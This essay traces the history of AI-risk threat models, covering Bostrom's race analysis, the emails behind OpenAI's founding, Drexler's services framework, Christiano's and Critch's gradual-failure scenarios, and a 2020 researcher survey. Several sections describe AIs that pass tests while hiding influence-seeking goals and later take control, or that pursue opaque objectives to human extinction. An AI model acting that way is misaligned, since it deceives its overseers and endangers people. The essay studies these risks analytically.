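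The race model therefore cannot have described the market. It combined earlier arguments about how powerful the first AI would be with standard game theory, and in 2005 Bostrom had already listed arms races among the dangers of a divided world. If anything anchored his estimate of lead times, it was more likely the Cold War than the AI industry, because all six of his lags came from the Cold War.

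The state of AI research influenced some of the details. Armstrong and colleagues thought the field was close to the case in which no team knows any team's skill, including its own, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or how to build it. That is the safest of their three cases, and a field would leave it as developers learned to compare their systems. Bostrom wrote that AI research "requires only a personal computer", which would make it harder to monitor than brain emulation. He could not rule out that a lone hacker would build the first human-level AI, but he allowed that it might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, so he was not simply assuming that future projects would be as small as those of his day.

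Bostrom also explained why governments were uninterested and what could change that, as a forecaster should. He wrote that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone believed that superintelligence was near. If prestigious scientists came to think it was, he expected the agencies to start watching and governments to nationalise any project that seemed close to a takeoff.

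The timing is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because Bostrom knew some of the people who would shape the industry. In the book's acknowledgements, he thanks Hassabis, Legg and the entrepreneur Elon Musk for discussions. The book's Library of Congress number dates from 2013, so he had probably written most of it before Google bought DeepMind. But he may well have had an early view of where the industry was going.

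The later commercial race does not confirm the model either, because the model describes what would follow if there were a race and includes no probability that one would start. The threat models may even have influenced the industry, since Musk helped found OpenAI the year after the book came out.

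## 2015 to 2018: fear of DeepMind's lead and the founding of OpenAI

By 2015, people who feared a singleton had a particular company to worry about, DeepMind. Google now owned it, and it was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. A group in Silicon Valley thought it would be dangerous if DeepMind built AGI first, and they founded OpenAI that December largely to prevent this.

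Their reasons are unusually well documented, because Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from the court case and from OpenAI's posts about the dispute. The selection is not neutral, because each side had reasons to choose emails that embarrassed the other, but the founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit could have influenced what they said.

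### A threat model with one company in it

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. He said it would therefore be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", without explaining what was wrong with Google, and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some sort of nonprofit.

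A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". But in the same email he proposed that when it was unclear how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

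Musk's fear was more personal. According to Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too*, he said in a 2025 deposition that it began with a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about what AGI would do to people. Musk came to fear "a unipolar world where any one person would control AI", and had DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in mind. In 2015 he wanted to name the new project "Freemind", in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

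In a February 2016 email, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two to three years. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had come from Google, was less alarmed. He replied to the first email that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that large computer clusters mattered less than the people who might have those ideas.

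By July 2017 Sutskever believed that hardware limited what researchers could discover. OpenAI had 600 of the graphics chips used to train neural networks. He estimated that Google Brain, a separate research group at Google, had about 100,000, and that Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, passed on a count showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading machine learning conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each.

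By the founders' estimates, Google therefore had a lead in resources, but neither chips nor papers could measure whether it also had a lead in AGI. Karpathy also pointed out that anyone could re-implement an advance almost immediately once it was published, which suggests that a lead in money would last much longer than a lead in methods. The resources also did not belong to Hassabis, since DeepMind had to rent 5,000 chips from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its program for playing the board game Go.

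### Many AIs as the remedy

OpenAI proposed to reduce the danger by having more AIs. In March 2016 a fact-checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI believed that spreading sophisticated AI as widely as possible was the best protection against a malicious one in private hands. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk a draft reply for approval. The draft said that many agents of about the same ability could keep any one bad actor in check, though Brockman would not claim that OpenAI had all the answers.

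Altman had used the same argument when OpenAI launched. He told the journalist Steven Levy that most people are good and together contain the few who are not. He said many AIs would probably do the same, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else. In effect, the founders had judged a multipolar world safer than a singleton.

Within a week, Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined two developers. Dr. Good tests an AI until confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the easier job, so the hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, having the best researchers is no longer an advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download their work, skip the testing and switch the AI on.

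Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. There would then be many roughly equal AIs, and the main question would be who owned them. But he argued that if AI went from cow-level to far above human intelligence in a month, sharing it would achieve nothing, because there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controlled.

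He then asked what the founders were afraid of. He argued that the government would step in if a company gained power slowly, as it had with Microsoft. A company could overpower the government before it reacted only if AI improved very fast, and then giving the research to everyone would also give it to people with bad intentions. He thought even a world run by Google would be a minor harm compared with extinction ("So Google takes over the world? Fine."). This is a strong argument against combining the founders' fear with their remedy, since the fear fits a fast takeoff but the remedy suits a slow one. The argument is weaker if a company gains power gradually with the government's consent, because Alexander relied on the government to object.

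In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) defended openness by arguing that the first human-level AI would need very large computing resources. If so, a careless individual could not simply download the plans and run them, though a careless company or government still could.

The essay reached OpenAI's founders on 2 January 2016, when somebody sent Musk a link and he forwarded it. Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarized the argument accurately and specified that the danger came from someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". Then he largely accepted it:

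- OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.
- The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science".
- Sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, for the sake of recruitment.

Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI did not entirely hide this position. Brockman conceded in his draft for *Wired* that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. But Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and OpenAI said in its official filings for 2016 and 2017 that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" (Fortune, 2026). Readers of those statements would not have guessed that the founders already expected to stop sharing everything.

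### Bostrom on what openness does to a race

Bostrom examined the question at length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which he circulated in 2016 and published as a journal article in 2017. He distinguished the control problem, which is how to make AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people who have it to use it for the common good. OpenAI's founders had mostly argued about the political problem. Bostrom agreed that openness helps with part of it, because a single developer is less likely to monopolize the benefits of AI if everyone has the same algorithms.

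The same equality makes the control problem harder. Developers who share code differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are likely to finish at about the same time. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a one-year lead could do this work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind a rival that skipped it. The leader faces a similar problem if safety measures slow its AI down, say by a factor of a hundred. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

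This agrees with the formal race model, in which close competition is dangerous, but Bostrom reached the conclusion by considering how much time a leader could spare. He concluded that openness about source code and science could well increase existential risk, but that openness about safety methods and a project's goals looked desirable.

Bostrom also answered the argument that many AIs would restrain a bad one. He argued that AIs built from shared code may all have the same flaw, and that openness makes shared code more likely. AIs may also interact in unexpected ways, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Even a stable balance among AIs would not necessarily protect humans, just as competition among early humans did little to protect other hominid species. Bostrom thought a balance might work if AIs with different goals competed for human customers,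 but he doubted it would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law on them.

Openness might even help a small group to take over. In a deliberately simple model, each researcher has any given key idea at a rate of r per year, and building an AI takes k such ideas. The chance that n researchers working together will have all of them within y years is

(1 − e^(−nry))^k.

If r = 0.01, y = 10 and k = 5, a team of ten has about a 10% chance of success, and a lone researcher has about one chance in 128,000. If open publication has already supplied four of the five ideas, k falls to 1, and the chances rise to 63% for the team and 9.5% for the lone researcher. Openness therefore makes the lone researcher a serious contender, but only if the last obstacle is an idea, as Bostrom noted. If the last obstacle is computing power, as Sutskever's 2017 estimates suggested, openness favors whoever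 is already rich.

The OpenAI founders' emails portrayed DeepMind as on its way to ruling the world, but Bostrom described the industry quite differently in the same period. He named Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, and wrote that most leading developers operated with "a high but not maximal degree of openness". Their researchers presented new work at conferences, the companies released software for others to build on, and people who changed jobs took ideas with them. He did not single out DeepMind, though he thanked its three founders for comments or discussion.

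His conclusions concerned the last stage before superintelligence and did not depend on either picture. He pointed out that openness in 2016 might do no harm if that stage was far off, because the information would have spread anyway. A project could start open and close later, but he added that if it kept this option, its openness would not be a credible promise to share advanced AI. This objection applied directly to Sutskever's plan, which was still private.

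### The same fear turned on Musk

OpenAI's need for hardware soon raised the question of who would control the organization itself. In the summer of 2017 the founders agreed to set up a for-profit company that could raise much more money. OpenAI (2024) published Musk's terms, which included that he would be chief executive, own most of the shares, and "unequivocally have initial control". Musk said this control would change quickly. He imagined a board that might grow to sixteen members if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world", and he wanted to appoint four of them.

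Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what success would mean. They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much. Musk replied the same day that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

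This letter is hard to explain as a reaction to whoever was ahead. OpenAI had a tiny fraction of Google's computing power, and four months later Musk described it as "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman and Sutskever were thinking about what would happen if OpenAI won, so they applied the singleton argument to it even though it was losing. The structure of the industry explains which company the founders feared first, but not why they feared one person controlling AGI, since that fear remained when they had a different person in mind.

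### Safety concern or commercial rivalry

The founders may have wanted to beat Google and presented this as a safety concern, and some of their emails fit that reading well. When asked about salaries, Musk mentioned his "extreme mental stress" as a reason to offer researchers more. Altman addressed his first proposal to a very rich potential donor. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers to keep people from joining OpenAI, Altman reported that the recruits were unimpressed because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". The safety concern was clearly useful for hiring, whether or not the founders also believed in it.

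The trial in the spring of 2026 added evidence about Brockman's financial interest in OpenAI. When Musk's lawyer questioned him about a journal entry on a "path to 1B", Brockman said that a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reported that he also acknowledged his stake in OpenAI might be worth more than $20 billion. Musk, meanwhile, was suing a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

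Other testimony suggests that the fear was genuine, at least in Musk's case. The first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" He said Musk brought Hassabis up "many, many times" and was "very consistent and fixated", according to AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of an article from The Verge. Musk probably wouldn't have raised the subject so often in private if he only wanted a slogan. Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). This testimony served Altman's interests in court, but the 2017 letter supports it.

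The letter is the best evidence of sincerity, because Brockman and Sutskever risked losing their largest donor by raising the question of control, and admitted that the prospect of financial return had kept them from raising it earlier. But Mother Jones reports that Brockman's journal also expressed a wish to "get out from Elon", so he had a personal reason to object to Musk's terms.

Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle any of this. The founders probably both feared DeepMind and wanted to beat it, and each motive made the other easier to hold. That mixture is a reason to distrust their choice of DeepMind as the threat more than their general argument, because people who already want to overtake a company may not demand much evidence that its success would be a catastrophe. The released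 emails contain almost nothing about what Hassabis intended to do with AGI, apart from Musk's remark about his philosophy.

### How a fear of one laboratory produced a second

Whatever their motives, OpenAI's founders changed the industry they were worried about. They began by bidding against DeepMind for the same few researchers, and raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch. Then they found they could not keep up without far more computing power. Although OpenAI had been set up to stop anyone from getting too far ahead, Sutskever's July 2017 plan called for it to have the best AI results each year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a start-up's chips.

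*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critique, argued that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone, and that OpenAI's published research would help create further competitors who might care less about safety. According to OpenAI, when Musk left in February 2018 he said that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he was going to build one himself. He started another competitor, xAI, in 2023.

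TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial fears an AGI arms race* (2026) argues that OpenAI's founders feared AGI in the hands of one organization, so they sought capital to compete with it, "creating the arms race we know today". The expert witness was the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), he testified that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

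TechCrunch's version gives the founders too much credit or blame. Large companies were already competing hard for AI researchers, and in early 2016 Brockman wrote that Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Before OpenAI had done any research, people in the field had told Alexander that competition was intensifying faster than anyone had expected. He thought the project looked like "an act of desperation" by people who saw no other way to get some safety work done. Some kind of race would probably have started without OpenAI. But the big companies mostly wanted better products, and OpenAI gave DeepMind a rival whose stated goal was also AGI. It is reasonable to think this made the race for AGI start earlier and made it closer, though nobody can say by how much.

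The founding of OpenAI complicates any attempt to explain threat models by market structure. DeepMind's lead influenced what OpenAI's founders feared, and their fear then helped create a market with at least two contenders, in which a race was easier to imagine. Someone who compared only the dates would see that writing about races followed the arrival of competitors, and could easily miss that an earlier threat model had helped create one of those competitors.

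### The promise to stop competing

The founders knew they might be making a race worse. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. That April OpenAI published a Charter saying it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

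Bostrom had recommended measures of this kind, including formal or informal pledges of collaboration, to reduce enmity between rivals. But OpenAI could easily avoid keeping the promise, because it would judge whether a rival was value-aligned, and its founders had told one another for three years that DeepMind, the leading candidate, might create a dictatorship. OpenAI would also have to agree that the rival was within two years of AGI, a forecast on which competitors are likely to disagree.

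But the Charter also said that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any real effect on AGI's impact on society, since policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. This gave OpenAI a reason to stay at the front of the race until the late stage at which it had promised to step aside. The new principles that Altman published in April 2026 leave out that promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

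## 2018 to 2021: many-actor failure scenarios while few labs led

While OpenAI's founders worried about which company would win, other researchers were describing catastrophes in which no single actor won. Bostrom had already given such outcomes a long chapter in 2014, but they became much more central to the discussion between 2019 and 2021. Yet only a handful of companies could train the largest AI models in those years, so anyone extrapolating from the leading companies had good reason to keep fearing a single leader.

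### Superintelligence as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, was a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that researchers had been wrong to picture advanced AI as a single agent with goals of its own. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), reduce the argument to a short chain:

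1. AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks.
2. AI can automate more and more human tasks, including the tasks of AI research.
3. Better AI therefore speeds up the work of making better AI.
4. Eventually AI can provide any service that people ask for, including the service of developing new services.

Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Yudkowsky had also expected AI to speed up AI research, but within a single system that rewrote itself. In Drexler's version, the improvement happens across the tools and methods of many research groups, and the products don't need to be able to improve themselves.

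His favorite example was translation. A superhuman translation system might need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry. But if its developers train it for quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge to translate, and they gain nothing by also making it an AI researcher. Self-driving cars show a similar separation between learning and doing. A company that pools data from a thousand cars gathers experience a thousand times faster than one car could. It uses that experience to train a better driving system centrally, then sends it to every car.

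Drexler concluded that an agent with open-ended goals would offer its makers very little that AI services could not. He still expected somebody to build one unless others prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so. He hoped that by then the world would have superintelligent services for security, which would keep such an agent from overpowering it.

CAIS is mainly what Shah would call a development model, an account of how powerful AI arrives, but Drexler also listed dangers. Services could help people with bad intentions, make products more addictive, or make dangerous agents easier to build. Services that depend on one another might also start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed, a possibility he left for further study. He also thought ordinary harms from AI, such as economic disruption, were likely to arrive sooner than people expected.

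He also did not rule out a single winner, because a group that automated its research with tools it kept to itself could open a wide and possibly decisive lead over the group in second place. He objected when people went from "this AI will be enormously capable by our standards" to "this AI will dominate", which is true only if nobody else has a comparable system.

### Hanson's comparison with fears of monopoly

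Hanson, who in 2008 had argued against a sudden local takeover, saw a similar argument in Drexler's report. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he compared the fear of one dominant AI with the prediction by Marx and Engels that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Many people still find that prediction convincing, but economists who study why firms grow have found that being large helps a firm only under certain conditions, such as when it must coordinate a task closely with its central decisions or can't easily write a contract for it. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and Hanson says most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge.

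He thought the same question applied to AI. A "lumpy" service covers many tasks because splitting them up would waste too much. If AI services are lumpy, one system may end up with a scope wide enough to be frightening.

Hanson quoted several critics who expected AI to come in large lumps, for technical reasons. Peter McCluskey used curing cancer as an example. Drexler wanted people to divide such a goal into narrower ones and check that each was safe. McCluskey thought this might delay the cure by hours or by months compared with an agent that pursued the whole goal directly. He had not found a case where the delay would clearly tempt people to use the agent, but he called this one "close enough to be unsettling". Shah argued that deep learning had repeatedly done better when developers trained one system on a whole problem than when they assembled a system from designed parts. He expected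 services to come first and a single general agent to outperform them later. Another critic argued that when many services need the same faculties, merging the services is more efficient.

Hanson replied that even the best machine learning systems of the day had a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much larger scope would need more. He complained that people in AI risk dismissed the history of business and software too easily.

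The critics have done better so far on the technical question. A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a language model that could attempt to translate, summarize and answer questions without separate training for each task. Today one general model can translate, write software and give medical advice. Drexler wrote in 2023 that his abstract model still fitted quite well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

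But this only partly undermines the case against a single dominant AI, because an AI that covers many tasks need not be the only one, and several companies now sell such models. In his analogy, Hanson treats a system's breadth and its owner's dominance as much the same problem, but they have turned out to be separate.

### Two ways to lose control gradually

Christiano (2019) wrote *What failure looks like* while working at OpenAI, and its scenario became the standard alternative to Bostrom's. He described two processes by which failure could happen, and said it would probably not look like the "stereotyped image" of an AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

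The first depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people care about. Trial and error can find the message that makes Bob vote for Alice more easily than the one that helps Bob work out whether he should, because nobody can score the second result. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal. Companies use it to raise profits, which eventually means manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces use it to reduce complaints, and in time the easiest way to do that is to hide their own failures. People notice and correct the measures for a while. But the corrections become too complicated for unaided human judgment, so people hand them over to AI as well, with another measurable target. Many people get richer meanwhile, and there may be no moment at which everyone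 agrees that something has gone wrong.

The second process starts in training. Developers search through enormous numbers of possible systems and keep the ones that perform well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes will also perform well, because good performance gets it deployed. Tests don't necessarily remove it, because a system that understands a test can pass it. Such systems then spread through the economy and behave helpfully for as long as that serves their purposes.

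Christiano described a "correlated automation failure" that begins during a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack. A few automated systems fail, the disruption makes others fail, and at some point people can no longer recover without the machines. Influence-seeking systems then change their behavior because they gain more by taking influence than by cooperating. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default.

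The phrase sounds milder than what he meant. Carl Shulman commented that the essay misled readers into thinking there would be no robot armies, when any army worth having would by then consist of robots. Vox had summarized the first process as one in which people merely become irrelevant. Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that a world with many AIs would stay that way, and described a path from many actors to a singleton. AIs might merge more easily than human organizations do, and a country that let its whole economy merge under one AI could gain an advantage over countries that forbade it.

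Christiano wrote that his expectations would move towards the stereotype if takeoff were fast enough, because nobody would have time to deploy AI widely. The underlying problems would be the same, but they would play out inside one laboratory. So his choice of scenario depended on the speed of takeoff, not the number of laboratories.

### The production web

Both of Christiano's processes involve AIs that don't do what people intended. Andrew Critch put more weight on competition itself. He had been a research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute and, according to his forum profile, an algorithmic stock trader. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several scenarios in which humanity dies out without any one person or machine causing it.

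In the main story, researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing companies turn it into software that helps managers and soon does most of the managing. Companies that keep human managers are slower and fall behind, so nearly all companies automate, and human workers leave with generous retirement packages. The most automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

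Goods become extremely cheap, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies have harmed anybody. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time people understand that the companies' real objectives don't include human survival, they depend on the companies for food and shelter and can't shut them down. The companies keep producing and eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

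Critch then changed the details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers in one version, and the banks automate instead of being bypassed in another. The ending stays the same because competition replaces any company or country that tries to deviate. He compared this with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person comes back, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person. By analogy, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might achieve very little.

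Critch claimed that such processes could happen at any speed. In one of his fast stories, self-reproducing factories appear after about a year. In another, a war starts when a country's automatic system for detecting attacks malfunctions.

In the discussion that followed, one objection was that competition alone might not be enough to produce the outcome in the main story. Companies whose AIs really served their shareholders could automate fully, trade in the web and produce as efficiently as the others, but it was unclear when they would spend their resources on something that killed their owners. If they never would, the story also needed AIs with the wrong objectives. Critch had included such AIs, since he described the companies' objectives as opaque products of training.

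The objection makes human extinction through competition alone less plausible, but efficient companies could still harm people who own nothing, or an environment that nobody owns. Drexler had a different reason for doubt. He accepted that competition would push people to let AI make fast tactical decisions, in markets as well as on battlefields. But he thought quality mattered more than speed in strategy, so leaders could take an AI's advice and still make the final choice. In Critch's scenario, companies can't do this because everyone around them negotiates at machine speed. Drexler and Critch disagree partly about how much of a company's strategy is a series of small, fast decisions, and neither had data on this.

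Later writers on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence without any sudden takeover, developed this line of thought further.

### Whether a slow takeoff can still have a winner

Kokotajlo disputed that a slow takeoff implies a world of many powers. He granted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a great power with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. A fleet from 1850 was useless against ships built a decade or two later. At ten to a hundred times the speed, a project would need a lead of between three years and about four months, and technology projects sometimes have such leads already. Even in Christiano's future, he put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

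Christiano answered that a project could not stay ahead while keeping its discoveries to itself, because it would have to trade for other people's machines, energy and inventions. Another commenter suggested that the project might sell access to its AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake that none of the critics had noticed. He had counted leads in two different ways. If a leader has H secret ideas, and a follower discovers r ideas a year, the leader is

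H/r years ahead.

If the leader has 100 secrets and a follower finds 100 such ideas a year, the leader is one year ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the same 100 secrets give a lead of about five weeks, and the leader needs 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

When every project keeps everything secret, the leader finds ten times as many discoveries, and its lead in years stays constant. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, although the distance between them grows. But if the leader makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, both projects owe most of their acceleration to the same research, and the lead in years shrinks quickly. Keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year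 one during the twentieth century.

He withdrew the argument but still considered its conclusion possible. He thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff would probably get far enough ahead. A company's share of research depends directly on how concentrated the industry is when takeoff begins, so market structure is a legitimate part of this forecast. By then, however, the catastrophe he found most plausible was a version of Christiano's second process.

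### What the researchers believed

The survey that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran in August 2020 shows how far opinion had moved. Some of their 75 respondents worked independently, and others came from organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the large funder Open Philanthropy. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* covered Bostrom's scenario, each of Christiano's two processes, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse.

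| Scenario, supposing that AI has caused an existential catastrophe | Average probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly takes over ("Superintelligence") | 16% |
| Many influence-seeking AIs fail together | 16% |
| AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure | 18% |
| War or misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

On average, respondents gave Christiano's two processes together about twice the probability of Bostrom's scenario, only seventeen months after Christiano had published them. But respondents disagreed widely. The middle half put the probability of takeover by a single AI between 5% and 20%, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

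These figures are shares of the total danger, and a share can rise while the danger itself falls. This matters for interpreting the 69% of respondents who had lowered their estimate for the single takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff carries a 20% risk of catastrophe from a single AI and a 10% risk from many AIs. A slow takeoff gives people time to react to both, so the risks fall to 2% and 6%. Someone who used to expect a fast takeoff and now expects a slow one would attribute 75% of the danger to many AIs instead of 33%, even though they now think a catastrophe from many AIs is less likely.

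Part of the decline may also have come from researchers dividing probability among more scenarios. According to the survey's report, almost every scenario except Bostrom's had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A researcher who joined the field in 2015 had one detailed scenario to consider, and by 2020 there were several.

### A crowded field with a narrow front

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, twice tried to list every active project to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries, according to GCRI's web page on artificial intelligence. Some of the increase comes from better counting, because the second survey found many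 projects that the first had missed. Fitzgerald and colleagues regarded 72 as a lower bound.

Hardly any of these projects could compete at the frontier. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest earlier model of the same type. When Critch published his stories ten months later, no other developer had announced a comparable one. Google had a model with more parameters, but it used only a small fraction of them for each word. Huawei and the Korean company Naver announced models similar to GPT-3 in size that spring, so by this rough measure OpenAI led by about a year. Google could probably have matched GPT-3 sooner.

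Few labs led the field in these years, so if researchers had based their threat models on the number of frontier developers, it would be strange for them to lose interest in a single winner then. Someone who thinks market structure shaped the threat models could answer that researchers were looking at the long list of AI projects instead. Drexler offers some support for this, since he described AI research as decentralized across companies and universities. But he added that access to large-scale computing would be critical and that private tools could centralize the field, so he can't have been relying on the field staying crowded.

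The actors in these scenarios are also mostly not AI developers. Critch's production web starts from one published algorithm, and his fastest version starts from software that a single company gives away. The scenario requires many competing companies that would adopt such software once it existed, and the economy had plenty of those in 2008 as well as in 2021. It would still work in a world with one AI laboratory and a million customers. The fact that few laboratories led the field in those years therefore counts against the idea that the AI market produced these scenarios, but it isn't evidence that the scenarios were wrong.

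### Whether gradual progress changed people's minds

A more likely explanation is the progress of deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers. Through the 2010s it gradually improved translation, speech recognition and image recognition, and companies sold each improvement as it came. People who had expected a single idea to transform AI overnight could see progress that looked more like ordinary engineering.

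The industry's influence on Drexler is explicit. He wrote the material for his report between December 2016 and November 2018 because he saw a growing gap between theories about powerful agents and the AI that companies were producing. He cited programs that automatically searched for better network designs as early signs of automated research. He recommended treating current trends "as an anchor for projections", though he allowed that something might break them. He expected AI to take the same form as the industry's products, separate tools for separate tasks, and this expectation has held up less well than his others. He seems to have anchored on what companies sold rather than on how many companies there were.

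The other authors relied on it much less. Christiano wrote that his concern about influence-seeking systems did not depend on a detailed story about modern machine learning and would apply equally to an economy that improved itself by trial and error. Critch cited Armstrong's race model and Scott Alexander's 2016 idea of an "ascended economy", in which companies run without humans.

The ideas were also older than the deep learning progress that supposedly inspired them, though that progress may have brought them a larger audience. Christiano had argued in 2014 that inventions usually spread too widely for one group to take over the world. Hanson traced Drexler's vision to a 1988 proposal by Drexler and Mark Miller for software made of small modules that trade with each other.

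Steady progress in AI products gave researchers some evidence for a slow takeoff. If a small team with a few deep insights were going to build the first powerful AI, there would be little reason to expect years of useful, steadily improving products beforehand. But this evidence was weaker than it may have seemed, because Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to begin only when an AI could do AI research as well as its makers, and no system in 2020 was close to that. Smooth progress up to that point is compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff afterwards.

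The survey had no question about why respondents had changed their estimates, so the best evidence on their reasons is anecdotal. One member of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the research on AI risk, described changing their mind in a public request for advice. The writer had believed for years in a fast takeoff "and therefore a unipolar world", but was now "at least half-persuaded" of a slow takeoff and a multipolar world. The writer credited two essays about such worlds and did not mention the number of AI companies.

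The new view left the writer much less sure what to do. Solving alignment perfectly seemed less urgent if there would be more than one chance to get it right, but races to the bottom on safety seemed far more worrying. The writer thought a few young laboratories might agree to spend an extra 10% on safety, but a trillion-dollar company would resist unless the public forced it to agree. A commenter replied that slow progress would also bring small accidents, which would frighten customers and regulators into demanding more care.

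The writer started with a view of takeoff speed and inferred from it what the future industry would look like. If the market at the time had been driving the change, the writer would probably have started with the industry and inferred takeoff speed from that.

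## 2022 to 2024: the commercial race after ChatGPT and the turn to state rivalry

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January 2023 it had more than 100 million users, according to Murray at the University of California, Irvine. In February Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival the same week. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, followed in March. Other companies took roughly a year to match it, but economists' data show the leading models were close in performance by 2024.

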